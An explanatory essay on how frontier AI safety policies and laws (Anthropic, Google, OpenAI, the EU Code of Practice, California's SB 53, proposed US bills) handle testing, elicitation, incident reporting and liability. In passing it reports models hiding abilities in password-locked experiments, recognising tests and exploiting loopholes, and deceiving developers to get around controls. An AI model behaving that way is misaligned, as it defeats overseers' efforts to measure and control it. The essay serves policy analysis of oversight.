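Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements, and would keep a sixfold buffer below the threshold. A model that just passed could then grow fourfold before its next test and still have a factor of 1.5 to spare. But most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation. If testers had missed one of them, its effect combined with the fourfold growth could have exceeded a factor of 20, well beyond the buffer.

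Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, along with a rule about using 1 percent of computation for elicitation. In its list of changes, Anthropic said "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to specify the buffer's exact size. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Anthropic's reasons are honest, but the changes leave outsiders with less to check.

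Google sets its alert thresholds so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach a critical level between two assessments. It also tests models with tools and extra computation, to allow for what people will build with them. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may respond by changing the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test has become too easy, but an outsider may find it hard to tell apart from lowering standards.

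OpenAI accounts for later discoveries without a number, by treating the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". This fits the experiments with password-locked models, where the first score was often far below the real one. But a lower bound doesn't show how much higher the ability goes. Many companies are even vaguer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies whose policies cover how often to test and only seven that address elicitation, compared with 12 that address accountability.

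The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, is more demanding. It names the same four dangers as OpenAI's newer framework, but signatories must also look for others, and their testing must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. This comes closer than a fixed list to covering an ability that nobody has named. SB 53 leaves such details to the companies, which must publish a safety framework and follow it or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

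The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. Test results also don't reliably predict how a model will perform in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

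The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said that a proposal for mandatory tests before release would depend on CAISI, the federal agency that would run them. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute thought that, because there are only about five leading laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

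### Reports from the outside world

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows between 2 and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. These rules can apply to an ability nobody predicted, which makes reporting the most useful of the four devices for unlisted abilities.

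The drawback of incident-reporting rules is that they usually apply only after someone has been hurt. SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A user who discovers a dangerous ability without harming anyone has no duty to report it. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, but an incident-reporting rule probably wouldn't have required them to.

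The reports are meant to help California improve later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. A year after the law passed, California still had to make basic choices, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs stronger outside testing and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

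California's approach is spreading, with similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on making companies write and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state rules. But many of these laws grew out of the companies' own policies, so they may well omit dangers that no company thought to list.

### What is law and what is only proposed

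| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025, voluntary | Thresholds set by the developer, open-ended testing, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports |
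| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Federal evaluations, no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft came out. The bill would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a supporter,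 argued in a press release on Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He wanted competing private verifiers instead of fixed rules.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

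The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would help most with abilities that tests can reveal before release. It would help less with a model that is already dangerous in training, or one that becomes dangerous when users find a new technique. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, could notice much earlier that a model in training is dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability applies even if no one had listed the ability that caused the harm, and it gives companies a reason to search for dangers that no rule mentions. Its effect is limited because a company can't pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing a different proposal, considered liability the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

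The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and by then companies will probably have replaced most of the models they sell today.
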